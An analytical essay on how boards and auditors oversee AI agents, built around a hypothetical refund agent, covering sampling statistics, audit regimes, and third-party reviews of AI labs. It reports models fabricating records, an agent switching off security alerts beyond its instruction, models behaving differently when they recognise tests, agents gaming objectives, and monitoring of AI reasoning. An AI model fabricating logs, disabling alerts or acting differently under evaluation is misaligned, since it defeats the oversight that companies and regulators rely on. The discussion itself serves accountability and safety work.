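The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension trustees. In late 2025 it reviewed how a selected group of the largest were using AI and managing the risks. It set out its findings on 30 April 2026 in a letter to everyone it regulates (APRA, 2026).

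APRA found that boards were strongly interested in what AI could do for productivity and customers, but many were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge managers effectively about its risks. It also found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, and didn't sufficiently examine risks such as unpredictable model behaviour and the effect on critical operations. A vendor can explain how its product works, but it has little reason to dwell on failures and doesn't know how the product performs on the retailer's own requests. Directors would learn more from the results of the agent's morning test on 2,000 past cases.

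APRA expects boards, at a minimum, to understand AI well enough to set strategic direction and challenge management, and to oversee an AI strategy that fits the institution's risk appetite. Monitoring and reporting should support that strategy, cover dependence on suppliers, and include "clearly defined triggers" so that people can act promptly when AI doesn't work as expected. The letter leaves the choice of triggers to each institution.

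In an attachment for executives, APRA criticised institutions for relying on occasional checks and samples, which work poorly for models that change over time. Few institutions had continuous monitoring that would promptly detect a decline in performance. Re-checking 500 decisions a day is still sampling and can miss a fault that affects very few customers, but it is far closer to continuous monitoring than an annual test is.

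APRA didn't state in the letter how many institutions it reviewed or how many of their boards fell short, so "many" is hard to interpret. But the institutions were among the largest in a closely supervised industry, and an ordinary company's board is unlikely to be better prepared. When APRA released the letter, it said it was not proposing additional requirements at this stage, but in the letter it warned of stronger supervision, and enforcement where appropriate, for institutions that don't manage AI risks adequately.

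### What directors report about their own boards

American surveys show that attention to AI has grown faster than the quality of the information directors get about it. NACD polled 132 directors of listed companies in June 2026, and 65% put AI among the top five issues on their agendas, up from 27% in early 2025, as Associations Now reports. A year before that poll, NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) asked 146 people what their boards had done about AI:

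| Action | Share of boards |
|---|---|
| Set aside time for AI at full-board meetings | 62% |
| Wrote AI oversight into committee charters | 27% |
| Had an audit of where the company uses AI | 23% |
| Established metrics for management's reports | 6% |

More boards have probably set metrics since then, but directors are still unhappy with what they receive. PwC found that only 18% of directors rated their information linking AI's outcomes and risks to business performance as good or excellent. The other 82% called it fair or poor, or said they didn't receive it, OKdiario reports. By comparison, 46% rated their information about AI strategy as good or excellent, so directors are apparently hearing more about management's plans for AI than about its results.

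Those figures come from PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which had about 600 respondents from American listed companies. In the same survey, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills, but only 27% rated specialist expertise in subjects such as AI or cybersecurity as very important when choosing a new director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), a news release from the business research group The Conference Board, reports a similar gap among large American companies. The share disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, while the share of directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025.

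The consultancy Protiviti and BoardProspects, which helps companies find directors, surveyed 772 directors and executives worldwide in late 2025. They found that 26% of boards discussed AI at every meeting (Protiviti, *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, 2026). Among organisations reporting high returns from AI, 63% discussed it at every meeting, compared with 13% of those reporting low returns. Protiviti treats this as a reason to discuss AI more often, but boards may also discuss AI more because it is already making money.

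PwC, Protiviti and NACD sell advice, training or other services to boards, so they benefit when directors feel unprepared. Directors who answer their surveys may also be unusually interested in governance. But APRA, which sells nothing to boards, found the same shortage of technical knowledge.

To oversee the refund agent, a director should be able to ask where the 0.5% comes from, who judged the sample and whether the supplier has changed the model since, and she should notice when the answer doesn't make sense. She doesn't have to know how the model works internally. PwC suggests that directors try AI tools themselves and take some of the company's own staff training. An expert on the board can help, but the other directors may then leave the questions to the expert.

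### A separate AI committee or an existing one

A board also has to decide which directors receive the committee report and the alerts. A separate technology or AI committee has more time for the subject, and the board can choose members who understand it. Audit committees already oversee the accounts, the outside auditors and often cybersecurity, so a 20-minute item on agents may be cut first when a meeting runs late. Separate technology or AI committees are uncommon. PwC puts the share of S&P 500 boards with a technology committee at 17%, up from 15% in 2021.

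The main argument for using existing committees is that agents affect most of what a company does. The refund agent's payments concern the audit committee, and the jobs it replaced may concern the committee that handles pay and staffing. An AI committee would need to coordinate with both, and directors outside it might assume it had everything under control. PwC advises against leaving AI oversight to a single committee. Adding a committee is also harder for a small board, which may have to appoint the same people to every one.

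Alphabet's case shows how little a new committee may change. In 2021 two pension funds brought a derivative suit alleging that the company's directors had ignored warnings about antitrust violations. Alphabet settled by agreeing to create a Risk and Compliance Committee and to spend at least $500 million on compliance over ten years. The funds' lawyers argued in Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) that senior compliance staff would report directly to the committee, so warnings would reach the board quickly.

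The judge, Rita Lin, who is also hearing the *Workday* case, asked how the settlement would help. The funds had alleged that the board ignored warnings it received, but the settlement seemed designed to make sure it received them. The funds' lawyers, Scott+Scott, replied in *Plaintiffs’ Response to June 18, 2025 Court Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that direct and regular oversight would help directors engage with future warnings. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why directors who had ignored one set of warnings would act on the next.

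The $500 million was also less impressive than it first appeared. Scott+Scott called it nearly four times what Alphabet had spent on regulatory readiness in the previous three years. That implies past spending of roughly $43 million a year, so $50 million a year would be an increase of about a sixth. Alphabet confirmed in its *Defendants’ Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that the sum was a minimum and not additional spending, and said it didn't track all its compliance spending centrally. Lin, who had said earlier that the reforms could "move the needle", approved the settlement on 30 September 2025.

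Under the charter in Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee*, the committee meets at least four times a year, and managers responsible for risk and compliance may contact it personally at any time. This direct access is useful for overseeing agents because managers can give an urgent warning without waiting for a meeting or going through the chief executive. The charter doesn't mention AI. The committee has the same three directors and the same chair as the one described in Alphabet's *Audit Committee*. The new committee may give them more time for compliance, but it hasn't brought in anyone with different knowledge.

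Most companies could therefore start by adding agents to an existing committee's charter and giving them a fixed place on its agenda. A separate committee makes more sense where AI is central to the business and the board has directors with the time and knowledge to serve. Investors may want to know which arrangement a board has chosen. Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that recommends how to vote shares, has asked companies that use or develop AI to disclose the board's role in overseeing it and how directors keep their knowledge current.

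Whichever arrangement a board chooses, its committees' responsibilities will overlap. At Alphabet, the audit committee kept oversight of operational reliability, while the new committee oversees legal compliance. An agent that crashed a service and exposed customers' data would concern both. The same person chairs both committees, so a warning would reach the right person through either committee. A company whose committees have different chairs should name one chair and a deputy in its alert procedure to receive such warnings.

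## Internal audit and outside assurance

Almost every figure the board sees about the refund agent comes from people who run it or advise on it. Internal audit tells the audit committee how far to trust those figures. For some questions the committee will want an outside reviewer, because the company's internal auditors lack the skill or because investors and regulators wouldn't accept their findings alone.

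### What an auditor tests

An auditor reviewing the daily cap, which should stop the agent after £2.5 million of refunds, first asks whether the cap would prevent the loss if it worked exactly as designed. A cap that counted each helper agent's refunds separately would fail this test, so there would be no point in checking whether it worked in practice.

If the design is sound, the auditor checks whether the cap worked throughout the period. Someone may, for example, have switched it off for three weeks in May to clear a backlog. The auditor can read the log of changes to the setting, add up each day's payments from bank records, and examine any day when the total came near the cap. If none did, the cap was never tested, and the auditor should set a low cap in a test copy of the system and see whether payments stop.

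The auditor also tests whether the company's records are good enough to reconstruct a decision. She might pick 25 refunds from the bank statement and trace each one back to the customer's message, which exposes payments that are missing from the log. She might then trace 25 approvals from the log to the bank to find refunds that customers never received.

Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that executives ask whether they can trace every action each agent took in the last 24 hours. An auditor should ask the same about a day several months earlier, because many systems keep detailed logs for only a few weeks.

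The agent must not be able to write or edit the log that the auditor relies on. OpenAI's own audits caught models fabricating records without telling the user, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In another case at the company, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. At the retailer, the payment system, not the agent, should record each refund.

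### Decisions that nobody can repeat

An auditor who doubts a decision by fixed-rule software can run the program again on the same facts and get the same answer. This often fails with an agent. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely options, so even the same version may refuse a request it approved a minute earlier. An update changes the probabilities, and when a supplier retires a rented model, customers usually lose access to it. The information the agent used may also have changed by the time of the audit. For example, the company may have added a paragraph to its returns policy, and the order may now show as closed. The auditor can ask the current agent why it refused a claim in March, but the explanation would come from a different model, whose only record of the original reasoning is whatever the company kept.

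Suppose a retailer's AI agent wrongly refused a refund for a broken kettle in March. If the retailer had kept the March version of the agent, an auditor could give it the same request 100 times. If it refused 97 times, the retailer probably owes money to many customers with similar claims, whereas three refusals would suggest that the error was rare. Without that version, the auditor has to search the log for similar refusals and judge each one.

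She can still judge whether a decision was right if the company kept the information the agent had at the time. The record should include the customer's message and photograph, the order as it stood that day, the wording of the policy and the agent's instructions, the model version, the result from each tool, and the action. That comes to 14.6 million records a year, many with personal data, so the retailer needs rules for both keeping and deleting them. A company that expects to defend old decisions might prefer a model it can download, so that it could keep a copy of each version and rerun a decision years later, though the result could still vary by chance.

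### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor checks n decisions, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n. The table applies the exact formula to an agent that decides 40,000 requests a day, at two minutes per check:

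| Decisions checked, all correct | Error rate ruled out | Wrong decisions a day at that rate | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 1,950 | 2 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 400 | 10 hours |
| 598 | 0.5% | 200 | 20 hours |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 4 | 1,000 hours |

The total number of decisions hardly affects the upper bound on the error rate, so a sample of 598 decisions with no errors gives almost the same bound for a quarter's 3.6 million decisions as it would for 100,000.

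Auditors often test only 25 to 60 instances of a control that people perform many times a day. That can be reasonable when they have other evidence, but finding no errors in 60 refunds would still be consistent with almost ten times as many wrong approvals as the retailer expects. For fixed-rule software, they may test one instance of each type of transaction and confirm that nobody has changed the program since. American auditing standards let them carry the result forward from an earlier year on that basis. This shortcut doesn't suit an agent, even though it resembles an automated control, because it may decide differently on the same facts and the supplier may change the model.

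Requiring a sample with no errors is also the wrong test for this agent. It wrongly approves about 0.5% of requests, so a random sample of 598 should contain about three errors and has only a 5% chance of containing none. That error rate is within the board's limit of 1%. Yet if the auditor checked 299 decisions and required every one to be right, the agent would fail more than three times in four. Checking 3,000 decisions would take 100 hours, but she could find up to 20 errors and still rule out a rate of 1%. She would expect 15, and the agent would pass about 92% of the time.

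### What the sample leaves out

If the agent got every decision wrong for one hour in the quarter, it would mistreat about 1,700 customers, but a random sample of 598 would miss all of them about three times in four. The sample can also miss small groups of customers. The agent refuses 60 people a day because they can't send a photograph. They make up 0.15% of requests, so the sample would contain about one of them. An auditor who is worried about such a group should draw a separate sample from it.

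The formula also assumes that each decision in the sample is independent of the others. Suppose the auditor saves time by choosing 20 hours at random and reading 30 consecutive decisions from each. If errors come in bursts, the 30 decisions tell her less than 30 scattered ones would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of decisions in each batch and ρ measures how strongly errors within a batch go together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for all or none. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.9. The 600 decisions are then worth about 154 independent ones, and if all are correct they rule out an error rate of about 1.9%, not 0.5%.

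A sample only describes the version of the agent that made the decisions, so an auditor's conclusions about November do not cover an update installed on 1 December. If the supplier updates the model every month, an auditor who wants to rule out an error rate of 0.5% for each version needs 12 error-free samples of 598 decisions, or 7,176 decisions a year.

The auditor may also fail to recognise some errors. If she notices only half of the wrong decisions she reads, finding no errors in 598 decisions rules out an error rate of 1%, twice the rate in the table. Planted errors can measure her miss rate too.

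### Checking every decision by software

Some tests don't need a sample. A simple program can compare all 40,000 decisions with the order records every night and list any refund that exceeded £200, went out twice, or came to more than the customer paid. It would also find the bad hour if the errors broke one of these rules. But it can't determine whether a photograph shows a cracked kettle or a dirty one.

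A second AI model could make that judgement. Suppose it catches 160 of the day's 200 wrong approvals and mistakenly flags 1% of the other 39,800 decisions. It would flag 558 decisions, of which 160 (29%) would be wrong approvals. A random sample of the same size would contain about three. If the retailer held the flagged refunds for people to review, and they caught half of the wrong approvals, it would save about £1.5 million a year for roughly £70,000 in wages. That is far better value than having people review every decision. Management should run this check, because auditors who ran it would later have to audit their own work.

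The auditor also has to test the checker, because one that uses the same model as the agent, or the same badly worded policy, is liable to approve the same mistakes. The auditor can plant 100 wrong approvals and count how many the checker flags. If it flags 80, its true detection rate for errors of that kind probably lies between 71% and 87%, although real errors may be harder to spot. The auditor should also sample the decisions it didn't flag. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic gives similar advice about AI systems that grade safety tests. It recommends comparing them with human experts, reporting the statistical uncertainty, and documenting the set-up so that others can reproduce the result. Without that documentation, the checker's past results would be as hard to reproduce as the agent's.

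Developers of the most advanced models often use one agent to monitor another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. A retailer can rely less on the reasoning text by checking payments and orders, which come from systems the agent doesn't control.

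### When a model recognises the test

The AI Security Institute has found that models often recognise when they are being tested. A test result may therefore show how a model behaves when it recognises a test, rather than how it behaves in normal use, which is what the auditor wants to know.

OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, Infobae reports. Their results seemed to depend on what they thought the test measured. They succeeded in 61% of attempts where they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 23% where they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions. The researchers studied only six models and matched tests to real cases only approximately. Even so, an auditor can't simply mark test scores down on the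 assumption that models behave better under test, because she doesn't know whether the scores are too high or too low.

At the retailer, the agent can easily recognise the morning run of 2,000 past requests as a test if the orders are months old and no payment follows. The run is still useful for spotting a sudden change, since each day's test is artificial in the same way. To estimate the actual error rate, the auditor should rely on decisions the agent made for real customers. She could also put last week's live requests through the test system and compare the two sets of decisions. A large difference would mean the test is a poor guide to live behaviour.

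### Agents and the company's accounts

If the retailer's shares trade in New York, section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to report each year on whether its controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, the external auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Management can't call the controls effective if it finds even one material weakness, meaning a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that they would fail to prevent or catch a significant error in the accounts.

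These controls protect the accuracy of the accounts. If the agent wrongly refunds a customer £50 and the books record the payment, the retailer has lost money but its accounts are still accurate. But if the agent promises £50 refunds to 200,000 customers in the last five days of December, the payments go out in January, and nobody records the debt, the accounts could overstate the year's profit by up to £10 million. The auditor would also be concerned if the agent exceeded its authority and the sums were large enough to affect the accounts.

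Companies can also use an agent as a control. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), a guide for boards, describes agents that review transactions as they occur, compare them with accounting policies, and flag possible misstatements. It advises companies to update their financial controls to reflect this use and support any reliance on AI with documented testing. KPMG sells that kind of assurance, but the advice follows from the rules. If an agent replaces the accountant who matched invoices to deliveries, the external auditor can no longer watch her work or check for her initials, and has to test the agent instead.

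Britain's equivalent is broader. Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code asks the board to declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. Material controls include operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones, so the board could have to consider those meant to stop unlawful refusals. The board decides which controls are material, but it would be hard to leave out those on an agent that decides £730 million of refund requests a year. The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, and companies with a December year-end will publish their first declarations in 2027. A company may depart from the provision if it explains why. The Code doesn't require an outside audit of the declaration, so directors will depend heavily on internal audit.

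Both regimes require an assessment of the controls as of a single date. A daily cap that failed from February to September could count as effective on 31 December if staff had repaired it and shown that the repair worked. Agents complicate this, because a model update on 20 December would leave the auditor with 11 months of evidence about a model no longer in use. But an agent produces new evidence quickly. An accountant who performs a control once a quarter gives the auditor four examples a year, while the refund agent makes 40,000 decisions on 21 December alone, so the auditor could check 598 of them before the year ends.

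### What a certificate proves

A model supplier may offer the retailer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. To issue it, an outside certifier examines the supplier's policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. The certifier usually returns for a shorter visit each year and a full reassessment every three years. The certificate is useful evidence that the supplier handles AI risk in an organised way, but it doesn't establish an error rate for any model, let alone for an agent the retailer built with its own instructions.

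The retailer should read the scope on the certificate, because it may cover one product or office and leave out the service the retailer rents. It should also ask for a report on how the supplier's controls worked over a stated period. American accountants issue such reports, known as SOC reports, on cloud and payroll companies. If the accountants confirm in one that the supplier tells customers about every model change, the retailer's auditor has less to check. If the report doesn't mention model changes, she should assume that nobody tested for them.

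### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside assurance is harder to provide when the question is whether a model might cause a catastrophe. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, has gone further than most in trying. In October 2026 it published a review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend.

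In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could judge the company's reasoning but did not verify the tests and monitoring behind it. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

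METR's reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A director who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. If the risk is low because models can't yet do much harm, that finding will stop being reassuring as they become more capable.

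METR (2026) had already raised test recognition in its March review of an earlier Anthropic report. Its main disagreement was that the models' awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence. The August report lists the same problem among its limitations. It also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, an extreme case of a reviewer sharing the faults of what it reviews, since Claude is Anthropic's own model.

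METR had far more access than in the misalignment review when it separately studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its related *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to take more on trust than with the misalignment review. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder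 for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI.) They committed to "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that each company will have internal controls to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical threats, and an internal team to make sure those controls work. An outside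 firm will audit the company, and the board will review the results.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced dates after a meeting with the six companies on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

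Under that timetable, a company could hire an auditor on the last permitted day, a month before the standards for the controls are due, and the board committee could then meet with little or no audit evidence. The Accord also appears to have no legal force. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing giving the government's new AI task force a role in enforcing the Accord, though Trump called the commitments "morally binding". But a signed commitment with dates gives directors something specific to ask about in January, and a board that ignores it will have trouble explaining why.

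OpenAI has linked part of its response to the Accord. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal limits its conclusions. An ordinary company could use the same terms when it hires someone to test its agents.

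### Whether outside reviewers are independent

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that on 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the staff and independence for the job, and that any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* also doubts the staffing, saying "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would force it to withdraw from such work.

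METR, which assesses AI models, runs on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and computing credits, Scripps News reports. Money is therefore less of a problem for METR than for accounting firms, which take fees from the companies they audit. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to it. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many such services to audit clients, made lead partners rotate after five years, and created a public body to inspect audit firms. KPMG's guide to agents still carries a notice that some of the services it describes may not be available to its audit clients. No comparable rules cover those who assess AI models, so each company and assessor has to negotiate terms, and the company can end the arrangement.

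The best reply to Gyges is that a reviewer with no ties and no access would have learned much less than METR did. Independent directors likewise seem to do little good where information is hard to get. Adding people and making the access hard to withdraw would answer more of the criticism than replacing METR with strangers who had to start again. These changes wouldn't remove the social ties, however. For decisions that could endanger the public, a regulator with its own legal right of entry would be a stronger check than any invited reviewer.

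Internal auditors have a milder version of the problem, because the company pays them too. The audit committee can approve the appointment and pay of the head of internal audit, and should ask how the team gets its data. An auditor who must ask the technology chief for each extract of the refund log can see only what she is given. Giving her direct, read-only access to the log would cost little.

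The lack of settled standards may be harder to fix than a lack of independence. Financial auditors check a company's books against detailed accounting rules and follow a second set of rules for how to check them. Auditors of AI agents have no equivalent rules for what error rate is acceptable in a refund agent or how much evidence is enough to show that a model is safe. Two competent firms could examine the same agent and reach opposite opinions, and a company could hire the more lenient one.

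Waiting for standards would leave agents unaudited for years, and companies can learn something useful without an overall opinion. Accountants already offer engagements in which the client specifies the tests and the accountant reports the results without giving an opinion. The retailer's audit committee could ask an outside firm to judge 3,000 random refund decisions, try to exceed the daily payment cap, and reconstruct 25 decisions from the previous spring. The firm might report that it found 17 errors, that it couldn't exceed the cap, and that four of the 25 records lacked the customer's photograph. Directors would then have to decide whether those results were good enough and whether they had asked for the right tests.

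## Where monitoring theory strains when decisions are continual

Directors follow monitoring theory when they decide for themselves what an outside firm should test. But economists developed that theory for managers, who make a few important decisions a year, worry about their pay and jobs, and mostly make different mistakes from one another. An AI agent that decides 40,000 refund requests a day fits this description poorly. It is harder to oversee than a manager in some ways and easier in others.

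### Approving a rule instead of a decision

A board ratifying a £40 million factory can examine the plans, but when the retailer's board lets an agent pay refunds of up to £200, it approves millions of payments that no director will see. The directors judge the rule, so their judgement depends on how well they and their managers foresaw the cases it would cover.

The obvious danger is a case that nobody foresaw. Blycha and colleagues borrow the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that if an objective leaves out something people care about, a system pursuing it will often push that thing to an extreme. An agent running an online business could respect a ceiling on each deal and a list of approved trading partners, and still mislead customers about prices. If the business told the agent to keep refund costs down, it could obey every payment limit but keep asking customers for more photographs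 until they gave up on their refunds.

People often repair such gaps as they work. Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that the common law requires someone who acts for another to interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask what they mean. A clerk who had to demand a fifth photograph would probably mention it to her supervisor. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that a bias towards pleasing people and following instructions may make an AI reluctant to challenge or refuse a request. The retailer can measure this by planting 50 requests that the returns policy doesn't cover and counting how many the agent refers to an employee.

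Even a board that foresaw every case would have to guess how common each one will be. Suppose the retailer's total cost, including staff time and bad refunds, depends on the agent's refund limit and on whether organised fraudsters are targeting it:

| Refund limit | Cost a day in normal conditions | Cost a day under attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £30,000 | £35,000 | £20,000 |
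| £100 | £15,000 | £50,000 | £15,000 |
| £200 | £10,000 | £100,000 | £65,000 |

Regret here means the extra cost of a limit compared with the best limit for the conditions that occurred. The £200 limit has the lowest expected cost only if the chance of an attack is below about 9%. Directors who can't estimate that chance could choose the limit with the smallest worst-case regret, which is £100. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) analyses this approach for a principal who can't rely on any estimate of what will happen and can't use payments to influence the agent. The best rule in its model is partly random. Few boards would set a refund limit at random, but they can still apply the principle of limiting worst-case regret.

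There is a good case that none of this is new, because every delegation of authority is a rule that a board approves in advance. Blycha and colleagues compare it to setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares, where the person who sets them fairly counts as the author of any trade within those settings. The retailer can also replay a proposed limit on last quarter's 3.6 million requests before the board votes, which no one can do with a factory. But a replay won't include the fraudsters whom a higher limit would attract, or any changes in the agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an agent's memory and skills may change after it receives its authority, so the board's approval should also limit how far the agent may change.

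Approval by rule therefore seems sound for common cases but weak for rare ones. The retailer could count the new kinds of case that turn up each quarter. If the number falls as staff improve the rule, they are anticipating cases successfully, but if it doesn't, the board is approving something it can't describe.

### Incentives for an agent with no salary

The manager in Jensen and Meckling's theory buys a grand office because she enjoys it. An AI agent has no such motive, yet the owners still lose money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces much of the remaining loss to two gaps: nobody can write down the company's objective completely, and the agent acts on information the company never sees, such as a vendor's web page. Pay can't close either gap, and Kolt argues that pay for performance doesn't readily apply to AI agents, whose problem is often competence rather than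 motivation.

This makes monitoring less productive. A clerk who knows that a supervisor checks a random 2% of her work has a reason to do all of it carefully, but checking 2% of an AI agent's decisions improves nothing until someone uses the results to change the agent.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) disagrees, arguing that capable agents do respond to liability, subsidies and punishment if these affect the agent's goals and the agent learns of them. Its evidence includes an interactive simulation in which language models adapt to changing legal payoffs. It adds that training builds responses to incentives into a model from the start. This is a fair objection to the view that incentives can't affect software at all, but the retailer would have to describe the penalty in the agent's instructions, and a model update could change the response. A penalty for wrong approvals could also lead the agent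 to refuse more customers who deserve a refund. The retailer could test this by describing the penalty to half the copies of the agent. If those copies made fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong refusals, and still did so after an update, that would suggest incentives work better than most governance writers think.

An AI agent's lack of personal motive also helps the board. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager makes less effort when the board investigates more, because the board is more likely to overrule the manager's favourite project. This offsets part of what the board gains from investigating. An AI agent has no favourite project to lose, so the board should keep the whole gain. An AI agent is also unlikely to resent heavy supervision, whereas stewardship theorists would expect a good manager to resent it.

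The people around the agent do respond to pay. If the customer-service director's bonus depends on refund costs, the agent's 40 unlawful refusals a day improve her results by £730,000 a year. Strine (2025) warns in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that employees will regard talk of ethics as "phony branding" if their pay depends on sales alone. The same applies to pay that depends on refund costs alone, so part of the director's bonus could depend on how many wrongly refused customers her team finds and repays.

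The supplier also needs an incentive to prevent bad updates. Suppose it charges £1 million a year and the contract caps its liability at one year's fees. If a bad update costs the retailer £8.1 million, the supplier pays at most about an eighth of that. A supplier that accepted a higher cap, or cut its fee whenever an update failed the retailer's tests, would bear what Jensen and Meckling call a bonding cost.

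### Errors that don't average out

A large number of decisions usually makes the total more predictable, but only if the errors are independent. A short calculation shows that even a small correlation between errors is enough to undo this effect.

Count each wrong decision as 1 and each right one as 0. If p is the chance that a decision is wrong, the variance of one decision is p(1 − p). If r is the correlation between any two decisions, their covariance is r × p(1 − p). The variance of the total over n decisions is the sum of the n variances and of the covariances, which appear n(n − 1) times because each pair counts in both orders:

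variance = n p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) r p(1 − p) = n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The standard deviation, a measure of how far the total typically strays from its average, is the square root of this. For an error rate of 0.5%:

| Decisions a day | Expected errors | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 4.5 | 29 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 14 | 282 |

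A correlation of r = 0.01 between errors hardly matters for one clerk's hundred decisions, but it makes the standard deviation of the total 20 times as large for the agent's 40,000. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would shrink relative to the expected total as decisions increased, and at 40,000 decisions it would be 7% of that total. With r at 0.01, it stays at about 1.4 times the expected total however many decisions the retailer adds.

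A seemingly negligible correlation of 0.01 would arise if the agent wrongly approved 5% of requests on about nine days a year and 0.39% on the rest, for an average of about 0.5%. It would wrongly approve about 2,000 requests on each of the nine bad days and roughly 156 on each of the others. A director who heard "200 a day, give or take 282" would not picture this pattern.

The correlation is also easy to miss. If bad days fell at random, about one quarter in nine would contain none, and the errors in that quarter would look independent. If bad days came in runs, as they might after an update, even more quarters would contain none. The risk team can still look for correlation in its daily sample of 500 decisions. Over a long enough period, the number of errors found each day should have a standard deviation of about 1.6 if errors are independent and 3.9 if r is 0.01.

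Human errors are also correlated. Reed and colleagues write that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional. That can't be right, because one wrong line in a training manual could mislead 400 clerks without any of them intending it. The comparison between the clerks and the agent therefore depends on how large r is for each. If clerks wrongly approved 1% of requests with a correlation of 0.0001, the retailer could expect 400 errors a day with a standard deviation of about 44. The agent makes half as many errors on average, but its bad days are much worse. A retailer can survive losing £100,000 in a day and should probably still choose the agent, particularly because one repair fixes every copy. A bank whose agent released million-pound transfers might reasonably choose the clerks.

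Using two suppliers helps only modestly. If each handled half the requests and their errors were unrelated, the standard deviation would fall only from 282 to about 200. Models from different suppliers also tend to fail on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although some answers may have been in their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest dataset covered 349 models, found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher among models with the same developer or architecture and among more accurate models.

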